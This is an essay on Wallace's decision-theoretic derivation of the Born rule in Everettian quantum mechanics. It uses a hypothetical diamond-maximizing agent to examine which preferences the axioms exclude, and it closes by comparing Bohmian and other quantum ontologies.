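Branching indifference means that the agent does not care about branching that leaves every reward unchanged. Wallace argues that branches have no definite number. He also argues that an agent that cared about such branching would have to keep track of microscopic events, such as radioactive decays, that have no detectable effect on it, and estimate how much branching each choice would cause over the entire future of the universe. He has another argument for people who think that an agent about to branch should be uncertain which outcome it will see. Suppose the press contains a hidden device that displays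 a random number from one to a million whenever the press makes diamond. The device creates a million diamond branches, but to the agent it only adds uncertainty about a number it doesn't care about.

As Mandolesi notes, the formal axiom makes the agent indifferent to any act that keeps the agent's branch within the same reward, even if the act causes no branching. The proof therefore also applies the axiom to erasures.

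State supervenience requires preferences between acts to depend only on the states the acts produce. Two acts that turn ψ into the same state differ only in what they would have done to some other state, which is irrelevant to an agent whose branch is in ψ. A critic could object that two successive measurements may produce the same state as a single measurement, and that the agent might care about the difference. Wallace replies that branching has no definite structure over very short times, so such a difference gives the agent nothing to care about.

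The last axiom, solution continuity, requires that if an agent prefers *U* over *V*, it also prefers any act sufficiently close to *U* over any act sufficiently close to *V*. An agent that violated it would have to distinguish acts with unlimited precision.

### The proof with carbon as the reward

Take an electron with equal amplitudes for up and down. Act A makes diamond if the spin is up, and act B makes diamond if it is down:

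$$\text{A}:\ \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|\text{up}\rangle|\text{diamond}\rangle+|\text{down}\rangle|\text{graphite}\rangle\big)$$

$$\text{B}:\ \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|\text{down}\rangle|\text{diamond}\rangle+|\text{up}\rangle|\text{graphite}\rangle\big)$$

By erasure, the agent's future selves can remove every trace of the spin. Both acts then lead to the same state, in which $|e\rangle$ and $|e'\rangle$ are the states of the erased records:

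$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|e\rangle|\text{diamond}\rangle+|e'\rangle|\text{graphite}\rangle\big)$$

The agent's future selves are indifferent to the erasure because it leaves their rewards unchanged (branching indifference). The agent is therefore indifferent between A and A followed by erasure, and likewise for B (diachronic consistency). It is also indifferent between the two acts with erasure, because they lead to the same state (state supervenience). Since its preferences are transitive (part of ordering), it is indifferent between A and B.

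The argument does not work if the amplitudes are 0.6 for up and 0.8 for down, because the diamond branch then has a length of 0.6 after A and 0.8 after B, and no erasure can make these lengths equal. A difference in phase would not matter, since the agent can erase it.

This step requires the Everett interpretation. In pilot-wave theory, the particles' exact positions determine whether the electron will turn out up or down. An agent that knew those positions would prefer whichever act was going to produce diamond, even if both gave diamond a weight of one half. If both outcomes occur, there is no such further fact for the agent to learn. Wallace compares this with the old idea that the faces of a die are equally probable because the die is symmetric. In a deterministic world with one outcome, something about the throw must break the symmetry for a particular face to land on top, but in the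 Everett interpretation nothing has to break it.

Next, compare an act that gives diamond in one branch of weight 2/3 with an act that gives it in two branches of weight 1/3 each:

$$\text{C}:\ \sqrt{\tfrac23}\,|\text{up}\rangle|\text{diamond}\rangle+\sqrt{\tfrac13}\,|\text{down}\rangle|\text{graphite}\rangle$$

$$\text{D}:\ \sqrt{\tfrac13}\,\big(|1\rangle|\text{diamond}\rangle+|2\rangle|\text{diamond}\rangle+|3\rangle|\text{graphite}\rangle\big)$$

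In the diamond branch of C, the agent's future self can measure another particle with two equally weighted outcomes (branching availability), which splits the diamond branch into two of weight 1/3 each. The future self does not care whether this split happens (branching indifference), so the agent is indifferent between C and C with the extra measurement (diachronic consistency). C with the extra measurement has the same rewards and weights as D, branch for branch, so by the erasure argument the agent is indifferent between those two, and therefore between C and D.

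The same method works for any weights. Suppose one act gives diamond in branches of weight 1/2 and 1/6, and another gives it in two branches of weight 1/3. Splitting each branch of the first act in half gives weights of 1/4, 1/4, 1/12 and 1/12. Splitting each branch of the second act in the ratio 3 to 1 gives the same weights, so by erasure the agent must be indifferent between the two acts. Wallace's equivalence lemma is the general result that an agent must be indifferent between two acts if they give each reward the same total weight. Because Wallace can split a branch in any ratio, he reaches irrational weights directly, whereas Deutsch used equal divisions and needed a limiting argument.

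The argument so far allows the agent to prefer less weight on diamond to more, or to ignore branches of small weight. Suppose it did not care what happened in a branch of weight 0.01. By the equivalence lemma, it would not care what happened in any branch of that weight. But branching availability lets it create a hundred such branches, and if it did not care what happened in any of them, it could not prefer diamond to graphite. The agent must therefore take account of every branch with a weight above zero. A branch of weight zero makes no difference to the state, so by state supervenience the agent must ignore it.

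An agent that prefers diamond must also prefer more weight on diamond, a result Wallace calls the dominance lemma. Suppose one press makes diamond with weight 0.9 and another with weight 0.36. By the equivalence lemma, the agent can treat both as acts with three branches, of weight 0.36, 0.54 and 0.1. The 0.9 press makes diamond in the first two branches and the 0.36 press only in the first, so they differ only in the branch of weight 0.54. The agent's future self in that branch prefers diamond, and the agent cannot ignore the branch, so by diachronic consistency it must prefer the 0.9 press.

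The last stage assigns utilities by a standard method in decision theory. A gram of diamond has a utility of 1 and a gram of graphite a utility of 0. The utility of a fifth of a gram of diamond is the weight *u* at which the agent is indifferent between having that fifth for certain and using a press that makes a full gram of diamond with weight *u*. Dominance ensures that there is at most one such weight, and the continuity axioms ensure that there is at least one.

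Suppose *u* is 0.2 and a machine makes a full gram with weight 0.3, a fifth of a gram with weight 0.5 and only graphite with weight 0.2. In the branch with the fifth of a gram, the agent's future self would be indifferent between keeping it and exchanging it for a press of weight 0.2. By diachronic consistency, the agent is indifferent between the machine and a version that makes this exchange. This version makes a full gram with total weight 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.4, so by dominance it is better than the press of weight 0.36. The machine's expected utility is also 0.4, with branch weights in place of probabilities.

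### What the theorem establishes

The Born rule theorem applies to any decision problem that satisfies the four richness axioms and any preferences that satisfy the six rationality axioms. There is then a utility function *u* on rewards such that, for every state ψ of length one in a macrostate and all acts *U* and *V* available there,

$$U\succ^{\psi}V\quad\text{if and only if}\quad\sum_r\|\Pi_rU\psi\|^2\,u(r)>\sum_r\|\Pi_rV\psi\|^2\,u(r)$$

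The function *u* is unique up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. Wallace also shows that the axioms are consistent by describing a simple model that satisfies them all. Mandolesi, who reorganised the proof and filled in its details, found several formal problems, suggested corrections and added an axiom.

Ordinary decision theory proves less than Wallace's theorem does. Its axioms imply that a rational agent acts as if it had some set of probabilities, but they don't determine which ones. An agent that is 99 percent sure that an apparently fair coin will land heads violates none of these axioms. Most decision theorists add the requirement that an agent's degrees of belief should match the objective chances when it knows them. Wallace instead derives the corresponding requirement for branch weights. Simon Saunders calls the theorem "a landmark in decision theory", in a manuscript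 quoted by Brown and Ben Porath, but Mandolesi concludes that Wallace's axioms are not reasonable enough to count as requirements of rationality.

If the carbon agent accepts the axioms, its translation is almost complete. Its old utility function gives each branch a number, and the axioms require it to multiply each number by the weight of its branch and add up the products. This excludes the rule *p*²*N* for a press that makes diamond with weight *p*, and every other rule that subtracts a penalty for variance.

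Such a rule violates the axiom of diachronic consistency. Suppose the agent values an act at its expected count minus the variance divided by *N*, which gives *p*²*N* for a press. A measurement produces two branches of equal weight. One contains only graphite, and in the other the agent's future self can choose between 0.45*N* for certain and a press with *p* = 0.7. The future self values the press at 0.49*N* and chooses it. Before the measurement, however, the agent values a plan to use the press at 0.35²*N*, or about 0.12*N*, and a plan to take the certain amount at about 0.17*N*, so it would want to stop its future self from using the press.

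The theorem leaves open whether the utility of a reward is proportional to its number of atoms. An agent for which a fifth of a gram has a utility of √0.2, or about 0.45, can satisfy every axiom, so it can prefer the fifth of a gram to the press of weight 0.36. The carbon agent used to value a 20 percent chance of a gram exactly as much as a fifth of a gram for certain, which would make the utility of a fifth of a gram 0.2. It can keep this scale, but the axioms also allow it to choose a new one when it learns that every outcome occurs. Wallace accepts such changes, as in his example of the person who once drove drunk.

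### How branch counting violates the axioms

Branch counting treats all branches as equally probable. Wallace's model stipulates how many branches there are, so branch counting gives definite answers in that model and must violate at least one of his axioms.

Suppose an act measures an electron and makes a gram of diamond if the spin is up. One of the two resulting branches contains diamond, so a branch counter values the act at *N*/2. If the act also includes a second two-outcome measurement in the diamond branch, which does not affect the diamond, then two of the three branches contain diamond and the value rises to 2*N*/3. (For a reward of utility *r*, Wallace gives the two values as *r*/2 and 2*r*/3.) Branching indifference implies that the future self with the diamond does not care whether the second measurement happens. Diachronic consistency then implies that the agent should not care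 beforehand either, but the branch counter would give up as much as a sixth of a gram of diamond to add the measurement.

An agent that takes the unweighted average over branches violates diachronic consistency, because its future self has one gram on average with or without the extra measurement. An agent that takes the unweighted sum violates branching indifference instead, because its future self counts two grams after the measurement rather than one.

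The axioms also exclude other rules. An agent that considers only the worst branch would be indifferent between presses of weight 0.9 and 0.36, since both leave some branch with graphite. This contradicts the dominance lemma. An agent that accepts no weight of terrible suffering, however small, in exchange for a benefit violates solution continuity. Wallace concedes that one could drop continuity and allow infinitely bad outcomes, but the agent would still use Born weights to combine utilities.

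### Uncertainty after the press has run

Sebens and Carroll (2015), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, derive the Born rule from a principle about belief instead of preference. Decoherence is much faster than thought, so an agent that makes a measurement has normally branched before it learns the result. Until then, each copy of the agent can know the entire quantum state and still be uncertain which branch it is in. Under Sebens and Carroll's principle, the agent's degree of belief in a result should depend only on the state of the agent and the detector.

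Suppose the carbon agent has run the press with equal amplitudes but has not yet looked at the gram. A lamp in another room is red in the diamond branch and green in the graphite branch. With the wiring reversed, the lamp would be green for diamond and red for graphite. The reduced density matrix of the agent and the gram is the same either way, so rewiring the lamp should not change the agent's degree of belief that the gram is graphite. The agent and the lamp also have the same matrix either way, so the degree of belief that the lamp is red should not change either. With the original wiring, "red" and "diamond" pick out the same branch, and with the reversed wiring "red" and "graphite" do. Writing *P* for degrees of belief with the original wiring and *P′* for those with the reversed wiring,

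$$P(\text{diamond})=P(\text{red})=P'(\text{red})=P'(\text{graphite})=P(\text{graphite})$$

so each is one half. For weights of 2/3 and 1/3, Sebens and Carroll use additional displays to divide the heavier branch in two, and show in the same way that all three branches are equally likely. The mathematics is close to Wallace's. They change the surroundings where he erases records.

They also reject branch counting, but for a different reason. Suppose Alice has measured a particle but not yet looked at the result. There are two branches, so branch counting would give each result a probability of one half. Bob then measures a second particle, but only in the "up" branch, so there are now three branches. Alice's probability for "down" would fall to one third, although nothing has happened to her or her detector.

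Sebens and Carroll doubt that diachronic consistency is a good reason to reject branch counting, because sensible agents violate it in cases of ordinary duplication. In an example based on one by the philosopher Adam Elga, Dr. Evil is in his moon base when someone creates an exact duplicate of him on Earth, in a replica of the base. Each should then think he is equally likely to be the original or the duplicate. Before the duplication, Dr. Evil accepts a bet that will pay the original $100 and cost the duplicate $300. Afterwards, both accept a bet that pays the duplicate $200 and costs the original $200, which is fair at those odds. Each loses $100 overall. If their beliefs are reasonable anyway, a similar loss does not prove that a branch counter is irrational, which counts against Wallace's use of diachronic consistency as a general requirement. He can reply that branching happens constantly,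 unlike this rare kind of duplication.

To decide whether to run the press, the agent needs a principle linking that choice to the degrees of belief it will have afterwards. Sebens and Carroll suggest that an agent should make the choice that its later selves, before they look at the result, will wish it had made. They admit that this principle needs further defence, and that it works only if each later self cares only about its own branch. An agent that wants diamond on its own bench meets this condition, so it can treat the weight 0.36 as its chance of finding diamond there. An agent that wants as much carbon as possible to exist across all branches does not meet it. That agent already knows the whole quantum state, so learning which branch it is in would not change its estimate of how much carbon there is.

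## Whether the argument binds an agent that values amounts of matter

The Deutsch–Wallace theorem attaches every reward to a single branch. This suits an agent that wants diamond on its own bench, because each of its future selves has one bench with a definite amount of diamond on it. An agent that wants as much carbon as possible in all of reality cares about a total across branches, which no single branch contains. It might also reject branching indifference, since a second branch with a gram of diamond looks like a second gram of carbon.

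Some agents that value amounts of matter are consistent with the theorem. One such agent ranks states by the expected count ⟨*C*⟩, which is the sum of the counts in each branch multiplied by the branch's weight. With a finite supply of carbon, this agent satisfies all of Wallace's axioms. Splitting a branch does not change the expected count. If a future self adds carbon to its own branch, the expected count rises by that amount times the branch's weight, whatever the other branches contain, so earlier and later selves agree about what to do.

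The theorem even covers an agent that values each extra tonne of this total less than the one before. An agent whose utility is the square root of the weighted total ranks acts in the same order as one that values the total itself, and the theorem concerns only the ranking. The square root matters when the agent is unsure which state an act will produce. Suppose a quantum machine makes 100 tonnes in half of reality by weight. A second machine makes 100 tonnes everywhere if its design is sound and nothing otherwise, and the agent thinks the design is as likely to be sound as not. The quantum machine has a utility of √50, or about 7.1, while the second machine has an expected utility of ½ × √100, or 5.

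So a weight of one half and a probability of one half are not interchangeable for this agent. Brown and Ben Porath (2020), in *Everettian probabilities, the Deutsch-Wallace theorem and the Principal Principle*, explain that Wallace distinguishes the utility function in his theorem from the one in ordinary decision theory, which also covers unknown facts. Wallace gives a further proof that the two utility functions must agree. This agent's two functions differ, so it must reject some premise of that proof.

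### Wanting more branches with diamond

An agent that counts the atoms in every branch without weighting the branches violates branching indifference. Wallace defends the axiom by arguing that there is no definite number of branches and that nobody can control branching. A sceptic in Wallace's paper asks why a rational strategy has to be one that somebody could carry out. Wallace answers that if it didn't have to be, the rational strategy for a share trader would be to buy only shares that are going to rise.

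The comparison shows that an impossible strategy is useless as advice, but not that there is anything wrong with wanting what the strategy would achieve. A trader can sensibly want to own shares that will rise without being able to follow the rule.

The lack of a definite number of branches is a more serious problem, because it leaves unclear what the agent wants. The agent could adopt a convention, such as dividing positions into cells ten nanometres wide and counting each cell with a non-zero amplitude as a branch. But Mandolesi points out that a wave function usually has a tail that spreads through all the cells. A typical state then has a branch in every possible macrostate, so the number of branches with diamond would be practically the same whatever the agent did.

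Ignoring branches below some minimum weight creates another difficulty. If the minimum is 10⁻²⁰, then after 67 even two-way splits, all of a branch's descendants fall below it, and the agent would have to stop counting their carbon. Mandolesi raises this problem for a similar proposal about which branches are real, and asks whether our world would be heading for extinction as we performed more experiments.

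The preference for more branches is therefore not contradictory, but the obvious ways of making it precise don't usefully guide the agent's actions. Mandolesi doesn't think this settles the question. He suggests, without offering finished rules, that one could average the number of branches over a range of grains in which it is fairly stable, or use only the ratio between the numbers of branches in two sets. He also argues that failing to show that branching matters doesn't show that it is irrelevant.

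In 2021, Simon Saunders proposed a rule for counting branches based on ratios. He divides the state into branches of equal amplitude, much as Boltzmann divided the possible states of a gas into cells of equal size. If the final state of the press is divided into 100 such branches, 36 contain diamond, and if it is divided into 10,000, 3,600 do. The total number is arbitrary, but the ratio always agrees with the Born rule. An agent that added up carbon over 100 equal branches would get 36*N* atoms for the press and 20*N* for a guaranteed fifth of a gram, where *N* is the number of atoms in a gram. With 10,000 branches, both totals would be a hundred times larger, so the agent would run the press either way. The rule gives an agent that wants to count branches a way to do so, but an agent that thinks amplitude has nothing to do with how much carbon exists has no reason to insist on branches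 of equal amplitude.

Wilson considers branching indifference the most problematic of Wallace's premises but defends it with his view that branches are alternative possibilities. On that view, a further measurement beside the diamond divides one possibility into two and adds no diamond to either. As before, this does not support branching indifference for an agent that cares about everything that exists.

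### Wanting a fair distribution

An agent can care about how carbon is distributed among branches without caring how many branches there are. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Huw Price argues that people who believed in branching might reasonably have such preferences. He imagines that a shark has bitten off his right leg and surgeons offer to replace it with a copy of his left. He then learns that they will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up with no legs. Price finds this much less attractive, and he does not feel better on learning that the copy will wake up in a branch of very low weight.

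Decisions in a branching world affect many individuals, so Price compares them with questions of distributive justice. A rule that maximises a weighted sum always allows small gains for many to outweigh a large loss for one. Many people reject such rules in ethics. They deny, for instance, that a surgeon may kill one patient and use his organs to save five others. Price suggests that a believer in many worlds might set a minimum and refuse to knowingly let any successor fall below it for the sake of modest gains to others.

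Hilary Greaves replied that every beneficiary in the Everett case is the agent itself, whereas in ordinary cases of justice the beneficiaries are different people. Price answers that decision theory has never required the beneficiary to be the agent. A dying person can sensibly choose between futures he will not see, based on what he cares about when he chooses. The carbon agent is a clear example, since its goal is not about itself.

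Wallace argues that an agent can get most of what Price wants by changing its utility function so that bad outcomes count for much more. This works for an example in Finkelstein's *Has the Born rule been proven?* (2009), where an Egalitarian prefers $2 in one branch and $3 in another to $1 in one and $4 in the other, with all branches weighted equally. If the utility of money is its square root, the first pair has an average utility of about 1.57 and the second 1.5, so ordinary weighting gives the same preference.

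It does not work for all of Price's examples. Suppose a parent can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. Many people would choose the equal division, although no child does worse under the unequal one. If each child's utility rises with money, a parent who chooses by adding up the children's utilities would never choose the equal division.

A similar point applies to the rule for carbon that subtracts a penalty for variance. It violated diachronic consistency earlier because the future self considered only its own branch, and so preferred a press that the agent had wanted it to turn down. If the future self still cared about the distribution across both branches, it would rank its options as the agent did beforehand.

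This agent violates a different part of the axiom, which Mandolesi calls branch independence. It requires that a preference between two acts not depend on branches where the agent is indifferent between their results. Mandolesi observes that Wallace never discusses this idea and that its counterpart in ordinary decision theory, the sure-thing principle, is controversial.

Mandolesi illustrates the problem with an equal-weight bet that pays $1,000 if an electron's spin is up and costs $100 if it is down. Suppose someone would accept this bet. Now suppose they have just lost a different bet, which paid $1,000 in the "up" branches and nothing in theirs. Branch independence requires them to still accept the new bet. But they might think that branches with $1,000 already exist, that another bet would only add more of them, and that this would not make up for the branches where someone loses $100.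 Mandolesi sees nothing in Everettian physics that makes this unreasonable, unless one already has some measure of how much the added branches matter.

Wallace's replies about branch number do not apply here, because the variance of the carbon count stays the same when a branch splits into several with equal counts, and the agent can reduce that variance by choosing a more reliable press. Price therefore seems right to complain that the theorem excludes agents with such preferences by assuming that value belongs to single branches, without showing any mistake in their reasoning.

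In practice, though, this agent would act almost as the theorem requires. Suppose it cares about the count *c* on one bench, and let μ be the weighted average of that count over all of reality. If the agent's own branch is only a tiny part of reality, the penalty for variance gives it approximately the utility function

$$u(c)=c-\frac{k}{N}\left(c^2-2\mu c\right)$$

where *k* sets the size of the penalty. The agent should then maximise the average of *u* over the futures of its own branch, using Born weights. With *k* = 1, a press that makes a gram of diamond with weight 0.36 is worth 0.72μ, and a certain fifth of a gram is worth 0.16*N* + 0.4μ. The agent runs the press only if the average bench in all of reality has more than half a gram of diamond. So Wallace is nearly right that a change of utility function can express a concern for fairness, but this function depends on the contents of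 other branches, which the agent can only estimate from theory.

### Mass as a weight and mass as a reward

David Albert proposed, not entirely seriously, a rule that multiplies the weight of each branch by the mass of the agent in it, on the grounds that there is "more of" the agent where the agent is fatter. If the diamond and graphite branches have equal weights, and the agent has a mass of 60 kilograms in the diamond branch and 40 in the graphite branch, the rule treats diamond as having a probability of 0.6.

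Wallace replies that Albert's rule violates diachronic consistency. Albert's agent does not care what it weighs now, but it wants its future selves to gain weight where things have gone well and lose weight where they have gone badly. Those future selves do not share this wish, so the agent would have a reason to hire people to enforce their diets.

The carbon agent also multiplies branch weights by amounts of matter, but it does so because it values the matter itself. Ten more bonded atoms in a branch of weight *w* add 10*w* to the total, and the agent's future self in that branch wants them too. Under Albert's rule, by contrast, ten more kilograms of the agent in a branch would increase the importance of everything else in that branch and reduce the importance of every other branch. Wallace's objection therefore does not apply to a utility function that counts carbon, even if the agent's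 own body is part of the carbon it counts.

### Wanting variety

In a 2004 seminar, Adam Elga described a student who prefers physics to history but would most like to study physics in half of the branches and history in the other half. Wallace asks what would stop the student in a history branch from switching to physics, since switching would not harm the one already studying physics. If the student would switch, the preference violates diachronic consistency. Otherwise, the student must value history chosen by a quantum process more than physics chosen against its result. Wallace then treats "history after the process" and "history" as different rewards, and the theorem applies. He compares this with a student in a single world who likes to let a coin decide.

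Suppose an agent wants one piece of graphite to become a diamond sculpture in one branch and a graphite sculpture in another. Wallace's answer works if the agent likes sculptures whose material is determined by an electron, because its future selves can keep a record of how the material was determined. The answer doesn't work if the agent wants both sculptures to exist, because a reward is a set of states of one branch. The graphite branch could contain a record of a diamond sculpture in the other branch even if the press there had failed.

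Mandolesi traces the difficulty to Wallace's decision to define rewards as subspaces. A subspace that contains two states also contains every superposition of them, so an agent that is indifferent between two states must also be indifferent between either state and their superposition. A slightly modified version of Elga's student is a counterexample, since someone who liked both subjects equally could still want one successor in each. The same definition cannot express an unweighted sum, because a single branch with a gram of diamond belongs to the same subspace as a superposition of a million branches that each contain a gram.

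Agents also cannot include every detail of how an outcome came about in its reward. Wallace notes that if they did, no two acts would offer the same reward, and decision theory could not define probabilities.

### Weights as degrees of caring

Wallace's axioms constrain preferences but don't explain why an agent should care less about a branch of low weight. *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse* treats the weights as measures of how much an agent should care about each future. In Greaves's example, signing a form will bring chocolate to one of the agent's successors and force another, who hates olives, to eat them. The agent knows that both will happen, so it isn't uncertain about anything. It signs if it cares enough about the first successor to accept the second's discomfort.

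Greaves thinks this reading makes Deutsch's proof less persuasive. The proof needs measurement neutrality, the premise that it does not matter how a device measures a quantity. A device can measure an electron's spin directly, or first entangle the electron with a second system that has many possible results and then measure the second system. The probabilities are the same, but the second method appears to produce many more branches. Someone who expects to have many successors could reasonably care about this difference, so it begs the question to insist that they should not.

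She rejects equal care for every branch anyway, because the number of branches is undefined. Describing the state with slightly different basis vectors can change the number enormously while hardly affecting the total weight of an outcome. She concludes that Everettians should accept caring about branches in proportion to their weight as something close to a basic principle. She compares this to self-interest, since people care about their own future selves and it is hard to justify that except by saying that this is what self-interest is. David Papineau had argued similarly that one-world theories give no agreed reason to act on objective probabilities either, so Everettians are no worse off without one.

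Greaves suggests that one may say there is "more of" a successor in a branch of higher weight, although every successor is fully real. Price cannot see why our concern for someone in pain should depend on how much that person exists. The carbon agent may find Greaves's suggestion more natural than a person would, because it has always cared how much of something there was. But it measured quantity by counting atoms, and a one-gram diamond in a branch of weight 0.36 has all 5 × 10²² of its atoms. Treating that diamond as 0.36 of a gram adds a new measure of quantity. Quantum theory makes this measure available, and it has the practical advantage of not changing when branches split, but it is not part of the agent's old goal.

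### Whether the axioms are demands of reason

Mandolesi objects to Wallace's use of the word "rational". Wallace calls his axioms requirements of rationality and then dismisses rival rules as irrational because they violate the axioms. He also argues that rational action is possible in a branching world because the Born rule satisfies the axioms. Mandolesi replies that both arguments assume the axioms are reasonable for someone who lives in such a world, which needs proof.

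He finds a similar circularity in the defence of branching indifference. Wallace says an agent should not care about a measurement that leaves the agent's rewards unchanged. If a reward is a tangible prize, such as a gram of diamond, the measurement leaves it unchanged, but the agent may care about more than the prize. If a reward is by definition everything the agent cares about, the measurement leaves it unchanged only if the agent is already indifferent to branching.

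The axiom of state supervenience raises a related problem, because it allows preferences to depend only on the final state of a branch. Arbital's original diamond maximizer valued the time that atoms spent bonded. Two acts could keep the atoms bonded for different lengths of time and still produce the same final state. Mandolesi considers the reply that the final state will contain records of what happened, but he points out that the proof uses state supervenience just after the agent has erased its records. An agent that values time would have to make the record part of the reward, and erasing it would then no longer be harmless.

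Finkelstein questions whether diachronic consistency is always a requirement, since sensible people sometimes know that their future selves will want different things. Wallace accepts isolated cases but argues that agents branch trillions of times per second, so constant conflict would make planning impossible. Finkelstein replies that nobody makes trillions of decisions per second, and he reports that Adrian Kent also disputes Wallace's conclusion. Finkelstein adds that an agent that follows the Born rule cares about the relative weights of its successors' branches, while the successors do not. This last point is weaker, because the axiom forbids conflicting preferences between acts, and a successor can be indifferent to its own weight and still agree with the earlier agent about what to do.

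Wallace has a better case against a rule that Price attributes to a "Heretic" in *Probability in the Everett World*. The Heretic accepts that two outcomes have equal amplitudes but weights them one third and two thirds, as if the initial state had been different. Price argues that erasing the records would not change her mind, because she thinks she is twice as likely to win by one route as by the other. Wallace answers that, after erasure, two acts can lead to the same physical state and still differ in value for her. An agent that values the amount of carbon in all of reality cannot follow her rule, because identical states contain the same amount of carbon.

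However, this argument depends on the agent's attitude to the whole state. Price notes, about a similar step in an earlier version of the proof, that defenders of the theorem can hardly rely on such attitudes and then refuse to consider other preferences about the whole state.

Finkelstein's most awkward example is a Stoic who satisfies every axiom but ignores weights. Whatever he chooses, all the money in the universe will tunnel into his pocket in some branch of minute weight. He expects to be the person in that branch, so he is indifferent between all acts. Wallace's theorem is true of him, but only with a utility function that assigns every reward the same number.

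A Stoic version of the carbon agent would expect the largest possible diamond whether or not it ran the press. Mandolesi excludes such agents by adding an axiom that requires an agent to prefer at least one act to another. Finkelstein objects that adding an axiom because the proof needs it defeats the purpose of deriving the Born rule from quantum theory alone. The carbon agent has a simpler reason not to become a Stoic. Its old utility function ranked a gram of diamond above a gram of graphite, so a rule that values every available act equally does not translate that function.

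### Whether an agent needs the theorem at all

Suppose the agent has run the press 1,000 times and found diamond about 360 times. It could set its probability at 0.36 from this record alone, without any theorem. Richard Dawid and Karim Thébault argued in 2014 that the theorem is therefore redundant in ordinary branches. In other branches, following it seems unwise. Some agents will have found diamond at least 900 times, although their branches have a total weight below 10⁻²⁷⁷. Their evidence supports a much higher probability, and they would be ignoring it if they kept to 0.36 because of the theorem. Brown and Ben Porath call the charge of redundancy a serious challenge to the theorem's defenders.

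March, in *Is the Deutsch-Wallace Theorem Redundant?*, defends the theorem on both points. She reads it as a claim about conditional degrees of belief. If *E* is an outcome and Π*ᴇ* the projection onto it, a rational agent's degree of belief *Cr* should satisfy

$$Cr(E\mid \text{Everett},\psi)=\frac{\langle\psi|\Pi_E|\psi\rangle}{\langle\psi|\psi\rangle}$$

An agent that has found 900 diamonds can accept this equation and conclude that the Everett interpretation is false or that the state is not ψ. Accepting the equation then conflicts with ordinary inference only if the agent was certain from the beginning that the interpretation is true and the state is ψ.

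As for redundancy, March argues that the theorem does more than tell agents how to bet. Every sequence of results occurs in some branch, so without a link between weights and probabilities, the Everett interpretation makes no prediction that experiments could confirm. An agent could treat the observed match between weights and frequencies as a brute fact, but that match covers only the kinds of experiment people have performed, whereas the Born rule applies to every kind. One could also add the rule as a separate postulate, but many Everettians want to leave the quantum formalism unchanged.

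The redundancy argument is stronger for an agent that wants diamond on its own bench than for one that values carbon in all of reality. The first agent can learn from the bench's record how often the press works. No record in the second agent's branch shows how to weigh the carbon in branches it will never observe, so it needs either the theorem's axioms or some other reason to use the weights.

Deutsch and Wallace also disagree about what their theorem establishes, as Brown and Ben Porath explain. Deutsch holds that probabilities come from the choices of rational agents and do not exist independently in the world, while Wallace regards branch weights as objective chances. On Deutsch's view, the only dispute with an agent that weighed the whole state differently would be about whether its preferences were reasonable, because there would be no further fact about chance for it to overlook.

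### Which preferences the theorem covers

The table sorts possible successors to the agent's old goal by whether they fit the axioms.

| What the agent wants | Whether the theorem covers it |
|---|---|
| As much diamond as possible on its own bench | Yes |
| The largest total in all of reality, with each branch counted by weight | Yes |
| Few branches with very little diamond | Yes, if the agent gives such shortages a very low utility |
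| A sculpture chosen by an electron | Yes, if the reward includes a record of the choice |
| Atoms that stay bonded for a long time | Yes, if the reward includes a record of the time |
| As many branches with diamond as possible | No, because of branching indifference |
| Equal amounts of diamond in all branches | No, because of branch independence |
| Diamond in at least 0.4 of reality by weight | No, because more weight on diamond must always be better |
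| Both sculptures, each in its own branch | No, because a reward cannot include the contents of another branch |

Only one of the excluded preferences, the preference for more branches, is undermined by the lack of a definite branch number. An agent could act on the other three, at least roughly, by building more reliable presses or basing choices on electron measurements. The theorem offers no independent reason to change these three preferences, since they conflict with its assumptions about what an agent may value.

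## The same predictions from different quantum ontologies

Most of the preferences that the Deutsch–Wallace theorem excludes concern what happens in other branches. An agent with such a preference needs to know whether those branches exist, but it can't find out by running the press, because several theories make the same predictions for the press and differ on whether there are other branches. These theories even differ on what carbon is.

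Arroyo and Arenhart sort these theories using Tim Maudlin's puzzle about three plausible claims that can't all be true: the wave function describes a system completely, it always obeys the Schrödinger equation, and measurements have single results. Everettians give up single results. Bohmian mechanics, also called pilot-wave theory, adds particles that the wave function leaves out, and collapse theories change the Schrödinger equation. QBists deny that the quantum state describes the world at all.

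### Particles guided by a wave

In Bohmian mechanics, every particle has a definite position *Q* at all times. The wave function always obeys the Schrödinger equation, and it determines how each particle moves:

$$\frac{dQ_i}{dt}=\frac{\hbar}{m_i}\,\mathrm{Im}\,\frac{\nabla_i\psi}{\psi}(Q_1,\dots,Q_n)$$

Here Im means the imaginary part, and $\nabla_i\psi$ is the rate at which ψ changes with the position of particle *i*. If |ψ|² gives the probability of each arrangement of particles at one time, it does so at every later time. The theory's predictions then agree exactly with those of ordinary quantum theory, as Allori, Goldstein and colleagues (2007) explain in *On the Common Structure of Bohmian Mechanics and the Ghirardi–Rimini–Weber Theory*.

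They hold that matter consists of the particles, and that the wave function only determines how the particles move. The carbon agent can therefore apply its count *c* to the actual arrangement *Q*, much as it did in classical physics. After the press runs, the wave function has a diamond part and a graphite part, called packets, and the particles are in only one of them. The agent doesn't know the particles' exact positions, so it values the press at 0.36*N*, where 0.36 is an ordinary probability.

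Some of the old ontology is still missing, because a good chemical bond depends on the electrons' state as well as their positions. Lazarovici (2019) explains in *Position Measurements and the Empirical Status of Particles in Bohmian Mechanics* that part of the world can often have its own wave function, which depends on the universal wave function and the positions of the particles outside that part. The agent could use this wave function to define bonds.

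The agent that wants to control temperature has a harder choice, because it has to decide whether it cares about how atoms actually move or about what its instruments would measure. The two differ for a particle in its lowest-energy state in a box. Its wave function has the same phase everywhere, so the formula gives it a velocity of zero, but a momentum measurement would find it moving because the measurement changes the wave function and sets the particle in motion.

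Even the number of carbon atoms depends on which Bohm-type theory is true. In *Are All Particles Real?*, Goldstein, Taylor and colleagues (2004) show that there is such a theory for any choice of which kinds of particle have actual positions, and that no experiment can decide between these theories. If only electrons have positions, a gram of diamond contains no nuclei and *c* is zero. In *Are All Particles Identical?*, Goldstein and colleagues describe a version in which mass and charge belong to the quantum state and the particles are just points. An agent in that world would need to consult the wave function to tell which points are protons.

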